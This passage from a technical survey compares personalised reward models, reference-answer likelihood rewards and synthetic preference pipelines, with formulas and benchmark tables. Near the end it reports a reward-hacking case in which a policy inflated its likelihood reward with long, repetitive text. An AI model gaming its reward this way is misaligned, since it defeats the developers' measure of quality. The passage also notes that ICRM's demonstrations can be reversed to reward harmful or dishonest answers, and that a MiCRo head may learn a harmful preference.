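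4. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two such rewards into the probability of the user's choice.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the recorded choices averaged over every possible z:

p(choices) = ∫ p(choices | z) p(z) dz.

Here p(z) is the prior, a standard Gaussian that describes z before the method has seen any choices. The integral is too hard to compute, so VPL maximises a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the integral into an average, over values of z drawn from q, of p(choices | z) p(z) / q(z | pairs). The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, which gives the evidence lower bound:

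log p(choices) ≥ E[log p(choices | z)] − KL(q(z | pairs) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the average log-probability of the user's choices when z comes from the encoder. For each pair, it is the negative of the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with rewards that depend on z. Maximising it trains the encoder to put useful information into z and the reward network to use it. The second term penalises moving the user's distribution away from the prior. This makes the encoder less likely to memorise individual users, and it keeps the values of z for new users within the range the reward network was trained on.

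For a single coordinate with mean m and standard deviation s, the penalty is ½(m² + s² − log s² − 1). For a user with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this is 0.82. In the example of short and long answers, knowing z lowers the average loss by 0.33 per pair, so the total reduction exceeds the penalty from about three pairs onwards. In practice, developers multiply the penalty by a weight, which is often very small.

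Different values of z can also produce rewards on very different scales, which makes it harder to train one policy for many users. VPL therefore replaces the raw reward with the average probability that the answer beats a sample of others, which always lies between 0 and 1. The policy also receives z as an input, so it can behave differently for different users.

Poddar and colleagues simulated users who each judged answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, using existing scores for those qualities. VPL estimated each user's z from two to eight labelled pairs. With two types of user and Llama 2 7B, VPL predicted 76.4% of choices, compared with 47.2% for a single Bradley-Terry score. With four types and the smaller GPT-2, it predicted 61.5%, compared with 53.5%. These tests suited VPL because the researchers removed the pairs on which all the simulated users agreed.

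### How VPL performed in later tests

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL often ignores z, a failure called posterior collapse. The encoder gives every user almost the same distribution, so the reward model goes back to scoring each response the same way for everyone. With four types of simulated user, this happened at every penalty weight they tried, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. With a 3-billion-parameter model, VPL's accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 57.1% for plain Bradley-Terry.

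Kim and Kim suggest two causes. Noisy choices about complicated texts make it hard for the encoder to learn anything stable, and a strong reward network can predict many choices from the answers alone. On their toy dataset about favourite pets, VPL scored 99.7% with a 3-billion-parameter model but only 75.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one, which fits the second cause.

Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), creates an opposite for each user by reversing all of the user's choices. An extra loss pushes the encoder to give the two users means of opposite sign and equal variances, which it can't do if it ignores the choices. SPL raised accuracy on the four-type data to 61.6%, and to 62.2% with the larger model, and barely increased training time.

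A z that varies between users does not always improve accuracy, though. In one setting with two types of user, 91% of VPL's latent coordinates varied, but its accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for Bradley-Terry. Developers therefore need to compare predictions with those of a single-score model as well as check for collapse.

Three other studies tested VPL on richer data. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used choices by about 850 real users of the chat platforms Chatbot Arena and PRISM. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used Chatbot Arena and human judgements of Reddit post summaries. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of model-written answers, one that met a user's personal criteria and one that avoided them.

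| Test | VPL (%) | Single score (%) | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2025 test | 54.9 | 68.3 | The single-score model had more training data |
| PRISM | 58.2 | 64.3 | The single-score model had more training data |
| Chatbot Arena, 2026 test | 64.9 | 80.3 | VPL used the smaller GPT-2 |
| Reddit summaries | 57.0 | 63.2 | VPL used the smaller GPT-2 |
| Personal criteria: arts | 58.3 | 59.3 | Only one query per user |
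| Personal criteria: lifestyle | 67.3 | 57.5 | Only one query per user |
| Personal criteria: society | 67.0 | 60.9 | Only one query per user |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of z. The large deficits on real users partly reflect weaker models or less data, and VPL's gains on two sets of personal criteria come from a version that Ma and colleagues had to adapt. General-purpose models also did better on those criteria without any information about the user, with Gemini-3-Flash scoring between 72% and 76%. The results show that a good general reward model is hard to beat, so a developer with plenty of pooled preference data should train one before trying to personalise it.

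Some newer methods do beat it. PerSPL represents each user as a set of weights over a few shared reward functions. It also gets extra training data by predicting which answers in an unlabelled pool each user would like. This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss alone does not provide, so PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average of each pair's scores towards zero. For example, scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt and scores of 1 and 0 on another would both move towards 0.5 and −0.5.

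On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL predicted 83.0% of choices for users in the training data and 81.0% for new users, compared with 80.3% and 78.1% for Bradley-Terry using the same features. On the Reddit summaries, PerSPL led by about six to seven percentage points. Personalisation can therefore improve predictions of real people's choices, but by much less than in simulations built around disagreement.

### VRM: weights that depend on the prompt

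People's preferences also vary with the question. For example, safety matters more in an answer about a missed dose of medicine than in a limerick. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) infers this kind of variation without information about the user.

The variational reward model has two hidden variables. The first, w, gives each objective, such as helpfulness or honesty, a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. A network uses the prompt alone to infer a Dirichlet distribution over w, the standard choice for such weights. The second, z, is a Gaussian vector of features inferred from the prompt and the answer. A final network turns w and z into a reward. Training maximises a bound like VPL's, with one term for predicting the choice and separate penalties for w and for each answer's z. An extra loss pulls w towards the preferred answer's pattern of scores across the objectives.

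Training used UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 annotations by GPT-4. With Qwen3-4B as the base, VRM reached 92.4% accuracy on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model. On the safety part of RewardBench, VRM reached 85.4%, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary model.

Liu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO. Using VRM instead of the ordinary reward model raised the length-adjusted win rate of Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.8% to 50.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the same measure fell from 55.3% to 52.0%, although the unadjusted win rate rose. Qwen3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, rose from 60.4% to 84.0%. GPT-4 annotated the training data and GPT-4o judged these tests, so some of the gain may come from a closer match to how that family of models rates responses.

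The source of the gain is also unclear. Removing the loss that ties w to the named objectives barely changed accuracy. The researchers also prove an upper bound on the model's error, but its main penalty is summed over all the training pairs and then divided by their number, so it approaches a constant instead of shrinking as the data grow. The bound therefore does little to explain why VRM works.

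### Variational in-context reward modelling

VPL compresses a user's choices into a vector. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduces variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM), which instead puts the labelled pairs directly into the reward model's prompt. The developer can change these pairs to apply a new standard without retraining the model.

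The hidden variable is the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 under the standard the demonstrations imply. For each answer, the model outputs a utility u and a confidence score s. Two formulas combine them:

μ = sigmoid(u₁ − u₂) and τ = softplus(s₁) + softplus(s₂) + 1,

where softplus(s) = log(1 + exp(s)) is always positive. The hidden probability then has a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, with mean μ and a spread that narrows as τ grows. With a mean of 0.8, its standard deviation is 0.12 when τ is 10 and 0.04 when τ is 100.

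As in VPL, the training loss has a prediction term and a KL penalty. The penalty measures the distance from a uniform distribution, under which every probability is equally likely, and its weight is λ/N for N demonstrations. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a single pair is lowest at

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With λ = 0.1, the best prediction is 0.92 for one demonstration and 0.99 for eight. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for a single pair has no such minimum, because it keeps falling as the score difference grows. Without the penalty, the method was no better calibrated overall than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained with the same demonstrations.

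On RM-Bench, ICRM's average accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. A conventional reward model scored 70.2% without any. Most people would agree about which answers in this benchmark are better, so even with 64 demonstrations the adaptable model was only about as accurate as the fixed one.

ICRM is more useful when the standard for judging answers changes. After seeing demonstrations with reversed labels, it followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of pairs in tests of safety and helpfulness, which a fixed reward model can't do. This flexibility is also a risk, because the reversed standard favoured harmful or dishonest answers, and anyone who controls the demonstrations can make ICRM reward answers it was meant to penalise.

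The researchers also used ICRM to train a policy on mathematics, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as demonstrations. The reward for each rollout was softplus(s) × u. Training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on this reward raised its MATH-500 score from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 50.4% using an exact-match checker and 51.4% using a conventional reward model. ICRM's lead over the checker was 17 problems. With λ at 0.5 instead of 0.1, ICRM scored 50.2%, slightly below the checker. These results are promising evidence that an inferred preference can substitute for a checker, but they give little reason to replace a checker that works.

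### MiCRo: several reward heads and a router

MiCRo assumes that each choice comes from one of K hidden groups. It keeps a 3-billion-parameter reward model frozen and trains K small scoring layers, called heads, on top of it. A router, a small network that reads the prompt, assigns each head a weight. The predicted probability of a choice is a weighted average:

p(choice | x) = Σ wₖ(x) × sigmoid(rₖ(x, preferred) − rₖ(x, rejected)).

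This first stage uses ordinary preference pairs, with no labels for groups or users. An added term discourages the router from sending everything to one head.

MiCRo's second stage trains the router to use context, such as an instruction that the user wants humour or scientific rigour. It needs about 50 labelled examples for each quality. For each example, MiCRo multiplies each head's weight by exp(−loss/T), where T controls the size of the adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two heads start with equal weights and have losses of 0.13 and 2.13, setting T to 1 changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12. MiCRo then trains the router to produce these weights from the prompt and context.

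Shen and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2, which has ratings of five qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and on RPR, which has nine more specific criteria.

| Training data | Test data | Single score (%) | MiCRo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9 | 82.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5 | 81.3 |
| Preference-700K | RPR | 80.0 | 81.1 |

The 16-point gain on RPR mostly reflects a weak baseline. The single score did far better on RPR when trained on other data, probably because RPR's own training pairs contain so many conflicting labels after the researchers removed the unanimous cases. With training data from Preference-700K, a much larger general dataset, MiCRo's lead shrank to about one point.

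### What personalisation requires from users and hardware

The methods need different amounts of feedback. VRM needs none from the individual user, and MiCRo needs a description of what the user wants. VPL used two to eight pairs in its language experiments, while PerSPL had 12 pairs from each new Chatbot Arena user. Users may not provide that many in practice. In Ryan and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data, the median was seven pairs per user, after they excluded everyone with fewer than five.

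In simulated control tasks, VPL needed half as many questions to reach the same performance when it selected those expected to reveal most about z. Labelled choices can be more informative than a description. Setting the weights of MiCRo's heads with 16 labelled test examples per criterion gave 89.7% accuracy on RPR, compared with 82.2% using context alone.

A hidden variable adds little work at inference if it is a vector or a set of weights. VPL can encode a user's pairs once and reuse z for every rollout, and MiCRo adds only a small router and a few linear layers. ICRM has to process the demonstrations as text, so 64 pairs of 300-token answers add more than 38,000 tokens to the prompt, although a server may be able to reuse much of that computation between rollouts. Methods that write a description of each user can be slower still. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tested SynthesizeMe on only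 a quarter of each user's examples because the method has to generate text repeatedly.

When users agree, there are no differences in taste for a hidden variable to capture. Poddar and colleagues found that VPL matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in this case, and also when they flipped half of a user's labels at random. VRM's gains on general data are consistent with this result because its weights vary with the prompt.

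Evidence from outside chat comes mainly from simulated robots. VPL learned which of several places a user wanted a robot to go or to put an object, while a single reward averaged the users' goals and often satisfied nobody. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that VPL's encoder began to output invalid numbers in two harder environments, a simulated humanoid and a robot in a kitchen. For language models, the VPL experiments measured how well the reward predicts choices but did not train a policy on each user's reward, so they do not show whether people would prefer the resulting answers.

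### Whether people can interpret the hidden variable

In VPL, users of the same simulated type often form clusters in the space of z, which shows that the encoder captures something about their preferences. But the training objective doesn't label the coordinates, so a developer can see that two users are close together without knowing what they have in common, and a user can't read the vector and correct it.

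MiCRo's heads are somewhat easier to study, because developers can test each one on labelled examples of humour, correctness or safety. Some heads outperform the others on several qualities. Shen and colleagues warn that a head may also learn a harmful preference, and suggest switching off any head that favours the rejected answers in safety data.

Each of VRM's weights is named after an objective because an extra loss ties it to GPT-4's scores for that objective. Since accuracy hardly depends on that loss, a sensible-looking weight for honesty is weak evidence that the reward depends on honesty. A better test would be to change only that weight and see whether the ranking of honest and dishonest answers changes.

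Describing a user's preferences in words avoids the problem of a hidden variable whose coordinates have no names. SynthesizeMe prompts a language model to explain a user's past choices, keeps the explanations that help predict other choices, and condenses them into a short persona for a grader to read. Ma and colleagues trained a model to turn a user's history into a rubric. Reward models were less accurate with the raw history than with no history, but the rubric recovered this loss and often raised accuracy above the no-history level.

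A readable persona can still describe its user inaccurately. Ryan and colleagues compared SynthesizeMe's personas with what PRISM users had said they wanted from a language model. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the personas, another model judged 56% of them a strong match for the right user and 46% to 47% a strong match for a randomly chosen user. Much of their content would therefore have suited almost anyone.

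## Rewards from the probability of a reference answer

A hidden variable can also represent reasoning. Many datasets pair a question with a reference answer but leave out the steps that connect them. A policy can write those steps before it answers, and good steps should make the reference answer more probable. On the syrup question, a policy that has written "300 / 120 = 2.5, and 2.5 × 5 = 12.5" will almost certainly continue with "12.5 ml". If it has instead divided 120 by 300, that answer is very unlikely. The probability of the reference answer can therefore act as a reward for the reasoning.

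Calculating this reward takes one pass through the policy. The training system takes the prompt and the reasoning from a rollout, appends the reference answer, and reads off the probability that the policy gives to each token of that answer. The policy doesn't have to write its own answer, so this reward needs no checker or grader. The pass is also fast, because a language model can process existing text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time.

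### Reasoning as a latent variable

Call the prompt x, the reasoning z and the reference answer a*. A policy can reach the same answer through many different pieces of reasoning, so its overall chance of giving a* is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

p(a* | x) = E[p(a* | x, z)].

Ideally, training would maximise the logarithm of this average, but a few samples of z give a biased estimate of its gradient. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, maximise a lower bound instead. Like the bound in VPL, it relies on Jensen's inequality, which for logarithms gives:

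log E[p(a* | x, z)] ≥ E[log p(a* | x, z)].

Suppose the policy writes one of two pieces of reasoning with equal chance, and they give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. The logarithms of the two probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30, and their average is −1.20. The logarithm of the average equals the average of the logarithms only if every piece of reasoning makes the reference answer equally probable.

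VPL needs an encoder to infer its hidden variable. Here the encoder would be a second language model that generates reasoning given the reference answer. Tang and colleagues avoid training this second model by sampling the reasoning from the policy, which makes the bound looser.

The gradient of the right-hand side has two parts. One is an ordinary reinforcement learning update that makes reasoning more likely if it gives the reference answer a high log-probability. The other is a supervised update that makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning. If the policy writes no reasoning, only the supervised part remains, and the method becomes supervised fine-tuning.

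### Four ways to turn token probabilities into a reward

Researchers have combined the token probabilities in several ways:

- VeriFree, introduced by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, uses the probability of the whole answer, p(a* | x, z), which is the product of its token probabilities.
- RLPR, introduced by Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, uses the average of the token probabilities.
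- The log-probability reward is log p(a* | x, z), the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. One variant divides it by the number of tokens.
- JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, gives a group of G rollouts the shared reward log[(1/G) Σ p(a* | x, zᵢ)].

When the reference is the only correct string, VeriFree gives the same expected reward as an exact-match checker but removes the randomness of sampling an answer. Suppose the policy would write the reference 30% of the time after some reasoning. An exact-match checker returns a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree always returns 0.3. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's gradient estimate never has a higher variance than the one from exact-match checking.

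RLPR averages the token probabilities of the reference answer, which makes the reward less sensitive than a product would be to a single improbable token, such as an unexpected synonym. In an example from Yu and colleagues, three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product increases fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.03, while the average moves only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without reasoning and sets negative results to 0. If the tokens average 0.8 with the reasoning and 0.6 without it, the reward is 0.2. RLPR removes prompts from the batch if their rollouts all score about the same.

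JEPO's shared reward tightens the bound, which approaches the true log-probability as the group grows. To measure one rollout's contribution, JEPO takes the shared reward and subtracts the same reward calculated from only the other rollouts. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the good reasoning gets log 0.5 − log 0.1 = 1.61 and the bad reasoning gets log 0.5 − log 0.9 = −0.59. With the plain log-probability reward, the figures would be 2.20 and −2.20. JEPO therefore penalises a failed rollout less when another rollout in the group succeeded.

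The methods also weight the supervised part differently. VeriFree multiplies it by the probability of the reference answer, so it has little effect after bad reasoning, while the log-probability methods give it a fixed weight. Zhou and colleagues describe a policy that reasons to 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. A fixed weight would still train it to write 6 after reasoning to 7, which could teach it to ignore its own reasoning. Tang and colleagues saw a related problem on short mathematical answers, where a large weight led the policy to memorise the training answers.

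### The effect of answer length

A product of probabilities shrinks quickly as an answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 3-token answer has a probability of 0.73, while a 300-token answer has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. The log-probabilities are −0.32 and −31.6.

If better reasoning raises the probability of every token in the long answer from 0.90 to 0.91, the probability of the whole answer becomes about 28 times larger. But the increase is still less than one in a trillion, so an update based on it is practically zero. The log-probability rises by 3.3, which is easily large enough to learn from. The average token probability rises by 0.01, whatever the length of the answer.

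Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by training only on answers of fewer than seven tokens. Yu and colleagues kept longer answers and tried replacing the average with the likelihood of the whole answer. Accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%.

### Results on questions with short answers

Both methods did well in their developers' own tests. Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with a 1.5-billion-parameter grader fine-tuned to recognise equivalent answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for the grader. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the two were level.

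Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions. Averaged over seven benchmarks, RLPR scored 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based checker, 52.0% for a policy trained with a fine-tuned grader and 49.4% for VeriFree. They also had people label sampled answers to 100 questions and measured how reliably each reward ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On general questions, the rule-based checker scored 0.61 and the grader 0.69, and the average token probability was at least 20% better than the grader. Even probabilities from a model with 0.5 billion parameters were better rewards than the grader's.

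VeriFree outperformed a grader in the paper that introduced it but did worse than one in the paper that introduced RLPR. Some of the difference may come from the prompt template, since Yu and colleagues found that one template lowered VeriFree's average by 8 points but hardly changed RLPR's. A comparison by researchers who developed neither method is therefore more informative.

### A comparison across short and long answers

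Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, contain mathematics problems with short answers. NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca, which contains general instructions with responses, have about 50,000 long answers each. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning without reasoning and, on the short-answer datasets, a binary reward from an exact-match checker.

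They measured success in two ways. In greedy decoding, the policy always picks its most probable next token, and in sampling it draws tokens according to their probabilities. They also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the reference answers:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. A perfect prediction has a perplexity of 1. These are the results for Qwen on MATH, with 32 rollouts per prompt:

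| Training reward | Greedy success (%) | Sampled success (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.19 | 16.63 | 8.92 |
| Binary | 55.85 | 55.36 | 8.25 |
| Probability | 56.46 | 53.32 | 5.85 |
| Average token probability | 57.41 | 47.34 | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.84 | 44.18 | 1.55 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.32 | 12.00 | 1.99 |

With greedy decoding, all the rewards work about equally well. The log-probability reward leads the binary reward by one point, but not consistently. Across the two models and two mathematical datasets, it was ahead in three of four cases with 32 rollouts per prompt but in only one of four with 4 rollouts.

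The differences in perplexity and sampled success are much larger, and they have a common cause. Raising the probability of a reference answer from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds almost nothing to a probability reward but adds 4.6 to a log-probability reward. The log-probability reward therefore trains the policy to keep some probability on every plausible answer. This lowers perplexity, but it also means the policy sometimes samples a less likely answer. In all four cases, its sampled success was between 7 and 13 points below that of the binary reward. For Qwen on MATH, sampling instead of greedy decoding lowers the log-probability policy's success by about 13 points, though it still does far better than the untrained model. Lowering the sampling temperature should recover some of that loss, because it concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, with greedy decoding as the extreme case.

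The low perplexity is also evidence that reasoning helps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly to predict the reference answers, yet the fine-tuned model's perplexity on MATH was 1.99, compared with 1.55 for the policy that reasoned first.

### Reasoning disappears on long answers

The results for Qwen on long answers look very different. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used 4 rollouts per prompt here, and the reasoning lengths include a few formatting tokens.

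| Training reward | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: reasoning tokens | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.27 | 226 | 4.04 | 84 |
| Probability | 3.27 | 225 | 3.66 | 17 |
| Average token probability | 2.78 | 10 | 2.46 | 15 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5 | 2.44 | 17 |
| JEPO | 2.78 | 14 | 2.45 | 17 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.77 | 5 | 2.44 | 5 |

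On proofs, the policy learned nothing from the probability reward, as expected, because the probability of a long answer is close to zero. The log-probability reward improved the predictions, but the reasoning shrank from about 226 tokens to 5, which were only formatting. At that point the method was effectively supervised fine-tuning, and it reached the same perplexity as supervised fine-tuning. Llama's reasoning collapsed in the same way.

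The cause of the initial drop in length is fairly clear. For 100 problems from each dataset, the researchers sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning from the untrained model and found that longer reasoning for the same problem tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer. The training algorithm compares rollouts for the same prompt, so it favours the shorter ones. The same drop occurs on the mathematics problems, but there the reasoning gets longer again once the policy learns to use it.

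It is less clear why the reasoning never recovers on proofs. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning both kept the reasoning long, but the reference answers became less probable. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers also fine-tuned the model to write good answers after existing reasoning. With this start, the reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the policy still only matched supervised fine-tuning.

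They suggest that the model may need more training to learn which parts of a long piece of reasoning were useful, or that it can do the necessary reasoning internally while writing a long answer. A simpler possibility is that a proof already contains most of its own reasoning. Each step helps predict the next, so an outline written beforehand would add little, and an outline of a different valid proof would make the reference proof less probable.

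Rewards other than log-probability can also eliminate reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), policies learned to label texts on questions of judgement. After about 70 steps, their reasoning shrank towards nothing, because guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward. Forcing the models to reason made most results worse, though one model, Mistral-7B, benefited.

### JEPO's gains with longer training

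Tang and colleagues report a better result on proofs. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on data from the same source, and at both sizes JEPO eventually predicted held-out proofs better than supervised fine-tuning did. Without the supervised part of the update, the 70-billion-parameter model levelled off at a worse result. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length also stopped JEPO from working well on proofs.

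Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training. Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. They also used larger models. The reasoning may therefore start to help only after long training, and a short experiment would not show this.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also somewhat biased towards JEPO, because Tang and colleagues matched the two methods by passes through the data. JEPO writes four pieces of reasoning for every prompt in each pass, which takes much more computation. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave supervised fine-tuning the same compute in their experiment with pre-trained reasoning, no method beat it.

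One comparison used 22,000 mathematics questions with mixed answers, at least 40% of which a rule-based checker could not verify. The policy trained with the checker did better than JEPO when the checker did the scoring. When a language model regraded the answers that the checker had rejected, JEPO did slightly better, especially on the questions that the checker could not verify.

### Scoring the answer as well as the reasoning

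VeriFree and the log-probability rewards don't use the answer the policy would have given. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) proposes a method, CER, that scores the sampled answer without a checker. It is based on the idea that two answers probably mean the same thing if the same reasoning makes both likely.

For each prompt, CER takes the reasoning from all the rollouts and calculates how probable each piece makes the sampled answer a and the reference answer a*. The reward is an average of the reference answer's probabilities, weighted by those of the sampled answer:

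reward = Σ p(a | x, zⱼ) p(a* | x, zⱼ) / Σ p(a | x, zⱼ).

Suppose the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, the reference answer is "No", and three pieces of reasoning give "No" probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. If they give the answer "It is not deterministic" probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, that answer's reward is (0.18 + 0.10) / 0.5 = 0.56. If they give the answer "Yes" probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.7, that answer's reward is (0.05 + 0.07) / 0.8 = 0.15. An exact-match checker would give both answers 0.

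Xiao and colleagues prove that CER's expected value equals the exact-match success rate, so it spreads the same total reward over more answers, including some wrong ones. On a counting problem with the answer 14, CER gave 0.752 to 14, 0.313 to 13 and 0.00004 to 94. They present the reward for 13 as partial credit for a near miss. But CER measures which answers tend to appear after the same reasoning, so a mistake that the policy often makes in otherwise good reasoning will earn credit simply because it is common.

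They trained Qwen3 models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics and averaged accuracy over four mathematical and two general benchmarks. The training times are for the smaller model on four H100 graphics cards.

| Reward | 4B policy (%) | 8B policy (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 45.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 47.6 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 58.7 |
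| Fine-tuned grader | 47.7 | 51.8 | 57.5 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 67.4 |

CER had the best average, by 1.0 point for the smaller policy and 0.5 for the larger. Its advantage was clearest on MMLU-Pro, where the larger policy scored 69.7% when trained with CER and 67.3% when trained with the grader. When the training data were mathematics problems, CER did about as well as the rule-based checker. CER therefore offers a modest gain where answers vary in wording, but none where a good checker exists.

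CER was also the slowest, because it has to calculate the probability of each distinct answer after each piece of reasoning. Using 4 pieces of reasoning instead of 16 cut the time to 55.6 hours and still gave an average of 48.0%. Scoring doesn't explain all the differences in time. The exact-match and rule-based checkers are both almost instant, but their runs differed by more than nine hours, probably because the policies wrote rollouts of different lengths.

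### How far the signal reaches

Reference answers exist for far more questions than checkers do. Textbooks, worked proofs and supervised fine-tuning data all contain them, and none of these methods needs anyone to write a test or a rubric. A fixed reference also removes one opportunity for reward hacking, because the policy can't alter the text whose probability is rewarded. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), part of the reward was instead the likelihood of the policy's own response, and the policy learned to write long, repetitive text that was easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

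The evidence for better answers, however, comes almost entirely from questions with short answers. MMLU-Pro covers law, health and history, but it is multiple-choice. On proofs, both Tang and colleagues and Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only how well the policy predicted the reference text, not whether its own proofs were correct. The value of these rewards for long answers is therefore still unproven.

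The probability of a long reference answer is also only an indirect measure of whether a policy gets the important parts right. Suppose the reference answer to the syrup question is 100 tokens long and includes the advice "do not take a double dose". If the policy's reasoning wrongly concludes that doubling is safe, the probability of "not" might fall from 0.9 to 0.1, which lowers the log-probability of the reference by 2.2. Reasoning that reaches the right conclusion but favours a slightly different style might lower the probability of every token from 0.90 to 0.88, which also reduces the log-probability by 2.2. If the reward is the average token probability instead, the change of style lowers it by 0.02 and the dangerous conclusion lowers it by only 0.008.

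## Reward models trained on synthetic preference data

A reward model trained on preference pairs needs no reference answer, so it can score a long answer as a whole. It also runs quickly because it doesn't generate a written verdict. Most of the cost is in the training pairs. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use synthetic ones.

A typical pipeline has four steps:

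1. Developers collect prompts or have a model write them.
2. One or more models write at least two answers to each prompt.
3. A labelling model picks the better answer. Its choice may depend on which answer comes first, so some pipelines ask several times in random order.
4. Developers remove ties, duplicates and doubtful pairs, then fit a reward model to the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Test results and synthesised programs can also supply the labels, but a language model has the advantage that its labels can include its confidence. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes rescaling the labelling model's probabilities for the two verdicts so that they add up to 1. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, the label becomes 0.75 for A. A reward model that fits this label exactly scores A higher by log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 points,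 whereas a plain label for A sets no limit on the gap.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Bai and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2022, in their work on Constitutional AI. Their reward model learned from human labels for helpfulness and machine labels for harmlessness. In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared policies trained on equal numbers of human and machine labels. In the self-rewarding models of Yuan and colleagues (2024), a single model both writes answers and ranks them.

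### Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest curated collections of preference pairs. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after curation. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, less than 2% of the curated set. The number may be closer to 100,000, since the annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months.

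The human labels mainly guide the machine labelling. In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on human-verified ones. They then found eight similar unlabelled pairs for each pair the reward model got wrong, but only one for each pair it got right with a probability of 0.9. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples.

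A second stage handled the tens of millions of remaining pairs without new human labels. A pair stayed in if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label; otherwise, language models judged it again. Another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided a further check.

To see how much the human guidance mattered, the team relabelled the human-verified pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

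| Labelling method | Agreement on objective questions (%) | Agreement on subjective questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without language models | 81 | 76 |
| Language models with human curation | 87 | 77 |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93 | 84 |

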